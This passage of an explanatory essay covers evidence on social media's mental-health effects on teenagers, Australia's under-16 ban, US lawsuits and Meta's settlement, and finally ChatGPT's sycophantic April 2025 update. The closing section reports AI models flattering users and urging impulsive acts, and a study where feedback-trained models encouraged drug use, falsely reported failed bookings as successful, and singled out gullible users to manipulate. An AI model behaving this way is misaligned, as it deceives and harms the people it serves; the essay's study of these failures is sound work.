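Meta also ran a deactivation study, which became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit by American school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the project, code-named Mercury, in which Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to measure the effect of leaving Facebook. According to internal documents, people who stopped using it for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

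The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and did not disclose the findings. Internally, the company blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about Facebook. Firstpost quotes an employee who disagreed, writing that "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison" and adding an unhappy face.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reports. This objection is serious because everyone who leaves Facebook knows they have left, whereas people in a drug trial may not know whether they received the drug or a dummy pill. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after leaving simply because they expected to.

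The same objection applies to the published deactivation experiments, but not to the college study. Few students in 2004 had heard that social media might harm their mental health, and they did not know they were part of an experiment, so the decline in their mental health is hard to explain by expectations. This makes Mercury's result more believable, at least in its direction.

Expectation effects would have been a good reason to improve the study. Meta could have asked participants beforehand what they thought would happen, or recorded their sleep, which is less open to suggestion than mood. The lawsuit presents Meta's decision to stop the study as concealment, and the unpublished result would have been useful to outside researchers. But Meta also took part in the larger 2020 experiments on the same question, and their findings on emotional state were published in April 2025, more than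 four years after the experiments ended.

### How much a small average effect matters

An effect of 0.05 SD is too small for anyone to notice in one teenager. Across a population, it can still be important. Suppose that the distress scores of 20 million teenagers form a bell curve and that 10% of them are above a clinical threshold. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If social media raises everyone's score by some amount:

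share above the threshold = 1 − Φ(1.28 − shift)

Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A shift of 0.05 raises the share above the threshold from 10% to 10.9%, an increase of roughly 180,000 teenagers.

This assumes that social media causes the whole shift, that the scores follow a bell curve and that all 20 million teenagers move by the same amount. The last is the least likely. In the table, the average shift is always 0.05 SD, but who is affected varies.

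| Who is affected | Share above the threshold | Extra teenagers above it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone worse by 0.05 SD | 10.9% | 180,000 |
| One in 20 worse by 1 SD, the rest unchanged | 11.4% | 290,000 |
| Half worse by 0.3 SD, half better by 0.2 SD | 11.6% | 320,000 |

The affected teenagers in the second and third rows start with the same range of scores as everyone else. The third row is the most troubling because more teenagers end up above the threshold than in either of the other rows, even though half of all teenagers benefit. An experiment that reported only the average would give the same result for all three rows.

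The same arithmetic limits how much of the rise in depression these effects could explain. For the American rate to go from 8.2% to 15.7%, everyone's score would have to shift by about 0.38 SD. A shift of 0.05 SD would have raised the rate to about 9.0%, which is roughly a tenth of the increase. An effect as small as those in the large experiments would be worth preventing, but it could not account for much of the rise unless the experiments miss most of the harm.

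### One person quitting and a whole year group

Experiments in which people quit Instagram may well miss some of its harm. As Bursztyn and his co-authors found with TikTok, people who quit alone miss out socially in a way they wouldn't if everyone left. The experiments are also short, and a break of a few weeks at age 30 cannot undo any harm done at 13.

In the college study, almost everyone at a college gained access to Facebook together, so the estimate includes effects on the whole group. If these were much larger than the effects on individuals, the estimate should be far above those from the deactivation experiments, in which adults left Facebook individually. It is 0.085 SD, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 SD in those experiments. This is evidence against a very large group effect, but the studies covered different versions of Facebook, and the college students already had friends and habits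 from before it existed.

To settle the question, researchers would have to restrict social media for whole year groups chosen at random. The trial would need to be very large because pupils in the same year resemble each other and share the same teachers and events. Suppose each year group has 150 pupils and 2% of the variation in distress lies between year groups. The trial would then need about 330 year groups, or 50,000 pupils, half of them with restrictions, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. A trial that assigned pupils individually would need only about 12,500, but it would miss the group effect.

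In January 2026, researchers including Orben announced a trial of this type in Bradford, in northern England. They planned to limit social media for whole year groups, with about 4,000 pupils in ten schools. This is the right design for testing Haidt's argument, but the trial may be too small to detect an effect as modest as the one Facebook had on college students.

Neither kind of study would identify a harmful feature. A person who deactivates Instagram, or a year group that gives it up, loses the ranked feed, like counts, private messages, advertisements and notifications all at once. If they feel better, any of these changes could be the reason. Finding the cause would take trials that changed only one feature for whole year groups, for example by switching off notifications at night or replacing the ranked feed with posts from friends. Only the platforms could easily run such trials.

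### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million for failing to comply, but children and parents face no penalty. The law goes further than any trial because, in principle, it removes a whole age group's accounts together, which is what Haidt argues for.

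Most children have kept using the platforms despite the ban. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed parents about six weeks into the ban. *Under the new age restrictions*, its report on the survey, found that fewer children had accounts but that a substantial proportion had kept them. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from an evaluation eSafety ran with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, then compared answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months after it.

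| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had a YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Had an Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% (not significant) |
| Used any restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
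| Agreed that children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The largest fall was on YouTube, where people can watch most videos without an account. The most common reason children gave for still having their accounts, cited by half of them, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. 18% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly, and 37% had listed themselves as 16 or older. eSafety, which enforces the law, has some interest in blaming the platforms, but independent researchers also found that many children still used their own accounts.

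Distress, wellbeing, self-esteem and sleep did not measurably change, but this is not evidence that social media is harmless. Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points, so if each child who lost an account gained 0.06 SD, the average would improve by only 0.006 SD. Chance alone would typically move an average based on 803 children by several times that amount. eSafety also concluded that it was too early to judge, because the conditions for the policy to work were not yet in place.

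The surveys had no comparison group of similar children without the ban, so even the changes that occurred are hard to interpret. Children did more homework, for example, but the first survey took place at the end of the school year and the second during term. They also used online games and messaging apps more often, though the increase in messaging appeared only among girls. Boys used social media less often, while girls used it as often as before. If girls are at greater risk from Instagram, the children who most needed the law's protection were the ones who did not cut back on social media.

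After the ban, the share of children who thought that most children their age used social media fell more than twice as much as actual use did. The share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed also fell, from 22.6% to 17.3%. These are small signs that the ban could ease the pressure on families to use or allow social media because others do. However, parents were as likely as before to worry that their child would be left out, and eSafety thinks publicity about the law may explain some of the shift.

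The ban has also had some drawbacks. The share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. About 20% of children reported a negative effect, commonly that it was harder to keep in touch with friends, while 11.5% reported a positive one and 65.4% said the ban had made no difference to them. The negative and positive figures were both well below what children had predicted before the ban.

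For *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 436 teenagers before the ban and 408 of them about three months later. Their main analysis compared those just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the law, so a sudden jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would suggest the law was working.

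The researchers found no clear jump in daily use at the cut-off, but the result is nearly uninformative. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to 83 points, and the estimate relied on only 49 teenagers below the cut-off and 38 above it. The researchers had designed the study to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, which would have been a very large effect for any law of this kind.

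Their simpler figures are more encouraging for the ban. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law reduced their daily use by 18 percentage points. But use may change differently at different ages over a summer, and it hardly changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. More than 85% of the under-16s still used at least one restricted platform.

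A larger version of the same analysis could miss a benefit shared by a whole class, because pupils just under and just over 16 often sit in the same classroom. To detect the group effect that Haidt describes, researchers would need to compare Australian teenagers with similar ones in countries without a ban. Such countries may become harder to find. Barnes and colleagues note that Britain announced plans for a similar restriction in June 2026 and that France's National Assembly has passed a bill covering under-15s.

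Neither study was likely to detect a change in mental health after three months. Both teams planned to survey their participants again at the end of 2026. eSafety also intends to add phone-tracking data and official records, and to continue until late 2027. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a separate four-wave study of mental health and how social media might affect it. If platforms close more accounts in the meantime, researchers will be able to study the effects of a much larger change in use.

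## The lawsuits that tied harm to design features

American judges and juries had to decide cases about Instagram while researchers were still arguing about whether it harms teenagers. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming one young woman, and a New Mexico jury penalised Meta for breaking consumer law. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to end a trial that several states had brought. These cases raised different legal questions, some of which did not require proof that a product had made anyone ill.

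### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230, the law that defeated the Rohingya survivors' lawsuit, stops American courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. A girl who develops an eating disorder therefore can't usually sue Instagram over the diet videos she saw there. Teenagers and their families instead sued over features the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and filters that alter faces. They also argued that the companies had failed to warn users of known risks, a claim that doesn't depend on what any user posted.

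In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design and run their own products, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Because the Ninth Circuit's Rohingya ruling still protects recommendations, a claim about late-night notifications is more likely to succeed than one about how a company ranks its feed.

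Thousands of people and organisations have sued. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, counts two groups of more than 3,000 cases each, one in California's state courts and one in federal court. Judges cannot try them all, so they pick a few representative cases, called bellwethers, to try first. The results are meant to show both sides how juries respond to the claims and roughly what the remaining cases are worth.

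### One woman's case in Los Angeles

The first bellwether trial in the California group was also the first social media addiction case in the country to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to the defendants' platforms as a child. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, liable for harming her health by designing their services to be addictive, and awarded her $6 million.

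Both companies asked the judge for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The companies challenged the verdict again in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Meta's appeal was still open in early November.

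Under California's usual test for personal injury, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instructions describe this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. The plaintiff needs to show only that the conduct was more likely than not such a factor.

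This test makes it harder for a company to win by pointing to other causes. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute, before a later round of Los Angeles trials, over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. Violence at home could explain a teenager's depression on its own. But it could also have led her to spend every night on her phone, in which case the violence and the app might both be substantial factors. Jurors would have to decide whether she would have been much better off using a different app while living in the same home.

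The companies have a stronger argument when they ask which feature caused the harm. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that plaintiffs find it hard to show that a specific feature harmed them. Published research gives plaintiffs little help, because deactivation experiments remove the whole product at once. A jury can compare a plaintiff's life with how it might have gone on a less compulsive version of Instagram, but nobody has observed that alternative.

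### Harm to one person and harm to a population

A scientist who reads that experiments find average effects of about 0.05 SD may think the Los Angeles jury must have been wrong. But an average that small is compatible with serious harm to one person. The probability that social media made the difference for someone who is ill is:

(illness rate with social media − illness rate without it) / illness rate with social media

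Suppose, as in the earlier example, that without social media 10% of teenagers would be above a clinical threshold for distress, and that social media raises average distress by 0.05 SD. The table is based on the assumption that social media lowers nobody's distress.

| Teenager above the threshold | Rate without social media | Rate with social media | Chance that social media made the difference |
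|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is worse by 0.05 SD | 10% | 10.9% | 8% |
| One in 20 is worse by 1 SD, and the teenager's group is unknown | 10% | 11.4% | 13% |
| One in 20 is worse by 1 SD, and the teenager is in that group | 10% | 39% | 74% |

If everyone is equally affected, a jury that blamed social media for a teenager's illness would usually be wrong. If the harm falls on a vulnerable few and the plaintiff is one of them, the same verdict would be right about three times in four. (The formula covers only people whom social media pushed over the threshold. It leaves out those who would have been ill anyway but became worse, and a jury could compensate them too.)

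So the case depends on whether the plaintiff belongs to the vulnerable group, and population studies rarely identify its members. A jury has evidence that those studies lack, such as the plaintiff's medical history and testimony from people who knew her, but it has no comparison group. If her mood worsened at 12, when she was spending hours on Instagram, the app may have been the cause, but many children's moods worsen at that age.

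The verdict is even weaker evidence about teenagers in general. People sue because they believe a product harmed them. Even if all of the roughly 6,000 cases came from individual teenagers and every one deserved to win, they would make up only 0.03% of a population of 20 million. The verdict does count against the much stronger claim that these products cannot seriously harm anyone, but few defenders of the companies need to make that claim.

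### New Mexico's two judgments against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 after undercover state investigators created a fake profile for a 13-year-old girl. Attorney General Raúl Torrez said sexual content and approaches from predators quickly flooded the account. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that the company had broken state consumer law and set the penalty at $375 million.

Fortune (2026) reports that the jury applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each violation, which implies 75,000 violations. The total is more than 60 times K.G.M.'s award, but it is not proportionally stronger evidence of harm, because this kind of penalty depends on the number of violations rather than on how much any child suffered.

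The second stage of the case did concern harm to a population. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) quotes the finding that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. Meta said it would appeal.

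Whether the evidence supports this finding depends on what "significant" means. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations would account for roughly a tenth of the national rise in teenage depression between 2011 and 2019, and a judge could fairly call that significant. But the estimate covers all social media, not only Meta's apps, and it holds only if effects measured mostly in adults also apply to teenagers. If "significant" means that Meta was one of the main causes, the finding goes beyond what the published experiments support.

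The judge treated Meta's platforms as a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a community. According to TechRadar's *New Mexico judge calls Meta a 'public nuisance'*, the judge compared the company to a factory emitting "noxious pollution". As a description of an externality, the comparison works for the costs to schools and clinics, and for the loss of company among teenagers whose friends are online. It works less well for users, because they chose to open the app, unlike a factory's neighbours, who didn't choose the pollution. That choice counts for less when the user is 12, or wants to stop and can't.

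Torrez had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. The judge declined to order them because doing so could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He did require Meta to improve how it detects children under 13.

### The states' trial in Oakland

A larger group of states had also sued Meta in federal court in 2023. They accused the company of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In 2026 the judge mostly refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial* says the case was to go before an advisory jury, which gives its opinion but leaves the decision to the judge.

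The states proposed penalties of $1.4 trillion, while Meta estimated $4 million. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* reports that the judge called the first figure "unreasonable" and the second "not even a slap on the hand". Penalties charged per violation can produce a gap this large because the total depends on whether each user, visit or misleading statement counts as a violation.

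No prospective juror in Meta's trial would describe Facebook or Instagram as safe for children, according to Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*. The trial opened on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey leading for the states. Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert. Meta settled on 26 August, before any verdict.

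### What Meta agreed to change

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that 52 attorneys general were involved, although the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counts 51. Meta guaranteed $12 billion, and the payments run over ten years. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The federal judge approved the deal for 29 states the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

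The main design terms apply to users under 18 on Instagram and Facebook. Since very few people change their settings, the last column of the table probably describes what most teenagers will get.

| Feature | What Meta agreed to | If nobody changes a setting |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | The limit applies |
| Night-time use | A block from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts it | The block applies |
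| Notifications | Silence from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Silence |
| Like and reaction counts | Hidden | Hidden |
| Filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | A ban | Unavailable |
| Personalised feed | An option to switch to a chronological feed | The personalised feed stays |
| Autoplay | Prompts that offer to turn it off | Autoplay stays |
| Infinite scroll | Nothing | Infinite scroll stays |

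The settlement sets strong limits on total use but leaves in place most of the features that plaintiffs blamed for excessive use. Fortune (2026) described curbs on infinite scroll as a core part of the agreement, but Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement leaves the feature alone. Meta must show teenagers a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in total, which will interrupt scrolling without ending it.

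A limit on hours is harder for Meta to work around than a ban on particular features. If Meta removed autoplay, its engineers could look for something else that kept people watching, but no new feature can push a teenager past two hours unless a parent allows it. The limit does nothing about the first two hours, though. Meta still gains if it can raise a teenager's use from 40 minutes a day to 110, and a feed full of dieting videos could do a lot of damage in that time.

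Hiding like counts may be one of the least important changes, despite its visibility, since Instagram's own test found that it made no difference to overall wellbeing. The case for the night-time rules is stronger because they address lost sleep directly, whatever the teenager was watching. All of these rules depend on Meta knowing who is under 18, the step at which Australia's ban has often failed. Meta has a year to introduce a system that separates children under 13, teenagers and adults to an agreed level of accuracy.

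An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

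That would be a loss for research. The restrictions end at 18, so Meta could compare the sleep and mood of users just under that age with those of users just over it, in a sample far larger than any Australian survey. Meta could also isolate the effect of one feature by introducing the terms one at a time for randomly chosen users. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, reports that Meta will also set up an independent foundation for social media research. The foundation will be most useful if it can publish results like these.

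### Why the settlement depends on Meta's rivals

Meta must pay about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion only if its competitors accept similar duties and make comparable payments. According to IAPP, Meta's summary ties half of that $5 billion to YouTube and half to TikTok. Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap, the owner of Snapchat. If the competitors agree, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops from two hours to one, and its night-time block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

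A company has a reason to pay more when its rivals are also restricted, because if it limits teenagers' use alone, it may lose them to a competitor. In the table, Meta and one rival each decide whether to set a limit. The points are invented and combine advertising income with the benefit of facing fewer lawsuits.

| Meta's choice | Meta's points if the rival sets no limit | Meta's points if the rival sets the same limit |
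|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 13 |
| Limit | 8 | 11 |

Whatever the rival does, Meta scores two points more without a limit. The rival faces the same choice, so both companies go without limits and score 10 each, although they would each score 11 if both had limits. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions may not be enough to escape it, because a company that sets a limit alone reduces teenagers' time on its own product by much more than it reduces their total time online.

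An outside constraint, such as a law, can solve the problem by binding all the companies at once. The settlement tries to do this with money. If state governments can get similar terms from Meta's rivals, they will collect another $5 billion from Meta, plus whatever the rivals pay. This gives dozens of attorneys general a large financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube. Meta also published an open letter to both companies, saying of the protections, "we cannot do it alone".

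Fortune interpreted the deal as partly an attempt to restrict those competitors. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, made a similar point to Bansal and Hendrix, saying that Meta was trying to move the whole industry towards strict age checks and controls. This may well be right, but the competitive problem is still real. A company can have selfish reasons for wanting its rivals restricted and still be correct that restrictions work better when they cover everyone.

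It is harder to tell how many teenagers would switch to TikTok after reaching Instagram's limit. Australian children used games and messaging apps more after the ban, but that is only weak evidence that many would. If most went to bed instead, Meta would lose little to TikTok, and its argument for waiting would be weak. Safer design also doesn't always hurt business in the long run, as Facebook found with its quality filters.

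The states evidently thought a one-hour limit was worth having, but under the arrangement, whether a teenager on Instagram gets one depends on what YouTube and TikTok decide.

### Whether design can be separated from content

The companies' main legal objection is that complaints about design are really complaints about content. If infinite scroll only does harm when users' posts are compelling or upsetting, a court that holds a company liable for the feature is arguably holding it liable for the posts, which Section 230 forbids.

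The objection is right that content and design often work together. Suppose a girl watches extreme dieting videos for 60 minutes a day with autoplay and 40 without it, and each minute does her 3 units of harm. She suffers 180 units a day with autoplay and 120 without it. If the videos were about carpentry, she would suffer none in either case. All of the harm with autoplay depends on the content, and a third of it also depends on autoplay, so the shares overlap, as they do for the causes of hateful views in Myanmar.

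A harm can have more than one cause. A faulty seat belt injures people only when there is a crash, but the other driver's fault does not excuse the manufacturer. If autoplay caused a third of the girl's harm, its contribution would surely be more than trivial. But plaintiffs need evidence about the feature itself. Without the figure of 120, which comes from a version of the app that the girl never used, a jury could not tell whether autoplay caused a third of the harm or almost none of it.

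Design is easier to separate from content in some features than in others. A notification at 2 a.m. wakes a child whatever it is about, and Meta can silence it without looking at any posts. Meta itself supplies the filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, so they hardly count as other people's speech. Autoplay and infinite scroll affect how easily a person stops, although the harm may depend on what they see. Feed ranking is the hardest to separate from content, because its purpose is to choose which posts people see.

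Changing a ranking formula changes which posts people see, and the courts have been wary of ordering that. Even the settlement only makes a chronological feed optional. One could still argue that ranking by predicted engagement is a design choice that favours no opinion, because it applies the same formula to every post. The plaintiffs' legal route around Section 230 works best for notifications and filters, and it has so far done much less about engagement ranking.

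Meta's agreement to design changes in a settlement is good evidence that the changes are technically possible, which weakens any later claim that they are impossible. Haley Hinkle of the children's advocacy group Fairplay argues that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta also accepts that law enforcers can regulate design. That goes too far, because a company can agree to a restriction in a settlement even if it believes that no court could have imposed it.

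### The claim that the harm was deliberate

Many plaintiffs say the companies acted on purpose. Massachusetts alleged that Meta purposefully designed Instagram to addict young users. Sarah Gardner, who co-founded the child safety group Heat Initiative, told Bansal that Snap's internal documents would show it had "knowingly addicted kids".

"Purposefully" and "knowingly" are different accusations. No one seriously disputes that the companies deliberately tried to increase use. It is much less plausible that anyone at Meta wanted teenagers to be depressed, because depression doesn't increase the company's income. The evidence fits the charge that Meta knew of a risk of depression and accepted it. The states relied heavily on Meta's own research to show this, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. Massachusetts alleged that Meta knew its practices could harm young people and chose growth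 over changes that might have reduced the harm.

Addiction is harder to classify as an unintended harm. If the harm is that people use the product more than they want to, it overlaps with the company's aim, because unwanted minutes also earn advertising money. A company could honestly say that it wanted only the minutes users enjoyed, but efforts to raise viewing time tend to increase the unwanted minutes too. Once staff have told their managers that some of the extra use is compulsive, it is hard to call that use unintended, except in the sense that nobody at the company would have minded if users had enjoyed it.

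An email in which an employee calls a feature addictive is strong evidence of what that employee thought, which matters for blame, but it does not show that the feature caused a particular girl's illness. Jurors who have just read such an email may find it difficult to separate blame from causation, and the companies have good reason to worry about that.

### Settlements before juries could decide

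Few of the bellwether cases have produced a verdict. In July 2026 TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with a Florida teenager who was due to go to trial in Los Angeles. The teenager then dropped the remaining claim, against Meta, five days before the trial was to start (Law360, *Teen Drops Meta Mental Health Suit Ahead Of Bellwether Trial*). In September TikTok agreed to pay the state of Alabama at least $100 million.

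The next Los Angeles trial was to combine the cases of Kadence, an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and Shawna, a 16-year-old from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled with both some weeks before the trial. Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, the week opening statements were due. The terms are confidential.

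This largely defeats the purpose of the bellwethers. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, described them to Bansal as a kind of statistical sampling, which fails if the parties keep taking cases out of the sample. One win in one trial is consistent with plaintiffs winning anywhere from about 3% to 100% of similar cases. If every winner received $6 million, 3,000 cases would be worth $1.8 billion at a win rate of 10% and $16.2 billion at 90%. Awards would also vary, which adds to the uncertainty.

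The settlements don't show that the companies know they are guilty, because the companies were predicting how juries would vote. They probably did fear losing, one enormous verdict, or the release of their documents. A company that expected to win most of its trials would have a reason to hold them, since each victory would make thousands of other cases cheaper to settle. Dickinson thinks the companies are settling even cases they might win, because causation is a subtle argument to put to a jury and the defendants are unpopular.

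The August agreement ended the participating states' claims against Meta, but as of early November 2026 claims by individuals and school districts remained, as did a separate Massachusetts case against TikTok. The appeals in Los Angeles and New Mexico may decide whether Section 230 bars these design claims, a question that private settlements cannot resolve. A ruling for the companies would put the K.G.M. verdict and many of the remaining cases at risk.

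## ChatGPT's flattering update and companion chatbots

Social media companies decide who sees the posts that users write, but a chatbot company's own model writes every reply, which makes the design much harder to separate from the content. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. It then published two unusually frank accounts of what had gone wrong.

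### The April 2025 update

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had updated five times in a year to adjust its personality and helpfulness. Training for each update included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly.

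OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes in the update weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

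The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because of the good test results. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the launch process did not include a test for it.

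The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was evaluating the model partly by the same ratings that the new reward had trained it to raise. If people like flattery, a more flattering model will do better on such a test. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't depend on users' approval.

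OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

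OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the cause. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, from 2 May, adds that changes to how the model used memory and recent data may have contributed, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI could test whether the reward based on thumbs ratings caused the problem by training one version with it and another without it, but neither account reports such a comparison. The reward is therefore a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

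OpenAI had foreseen this harm in general terms but did not check for it. It responded much faster than Facebook did when Facebook's staff found that reshares were spreading false content. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. Still, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and neither account estimates how many acted on bad advice during those few days.

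### How training on approval produces flattery

A simplified reward with two parts shows how this can happen:

reward = (1 − a) × quality + a × approval

Here a is the weight on users' approval. Suppose a user asks about putting their savings into a weak business idea, and the model can either point out the problems or praise the plan. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward if a = 0.1 | Reward if a = 0.4 |
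|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the problems | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| Praises the plan | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.715 | 0.760 |

Training favours the candid answer when the weight on approval (*a*) is low. When *a* rises above about 0.29, training favours praise, even though nobody at the company has decided that the model should flatter people and the user has not asked it to.

The sum resembles the one that scores posts in a feed, but its consequences differ. A ranking algorithm can only choose among posts that people have already written. Training changes the model that writes the answers, so a habit it learns from questions about business plans may carry over to questions about medication or a quarrel with a sister. A company can reduce the weight on replies in a feed and re-sort the same posts immediately, but a chatbot company has to retrain the model, restore an old one or try to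 correct it with instructions. Someone may object in the comments to a post that flatters its readers, but a conversation with a chatbot usually has no other readers.

A thumbs-up is a form of engagement, much like a Facebook like. It is more deliberate than viewing time because the user has to stop and give an opinion. The April update is therefore a warning about relying on stated preferences too. A user's rating of an answer straight after reading it does not show whether the advice was any good.

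### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of training could go badly wrong. The researchers took a small open model from Meta that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model, which played the users.

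In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence in the first setting and claimed that failed bookings had gone through in the second.

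The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the other 98% appropriate advice. It distinguished them by cues in their background information, which described the 2% as gullible or overdependent. The result also held without those descriptions.

An average would hide this kind of harm. Suppose half of all answers get a thumbs-up, and harmful encouragement raises that to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible. Approval across all users would rise from 50% to 50.8%, which a company would record as a small improvement. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original.

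Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling.

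The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had set up to reward harm. It therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but doesn't measure how often ChatGPT manipulates people. Still, it makes it harder to argue that sycophancy from user feedback was unforeseeable in April 2025.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how common flattery is, whether people like it and how it affects them. They first gave 11 leading models three sets of questions and statements about people's behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the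 wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

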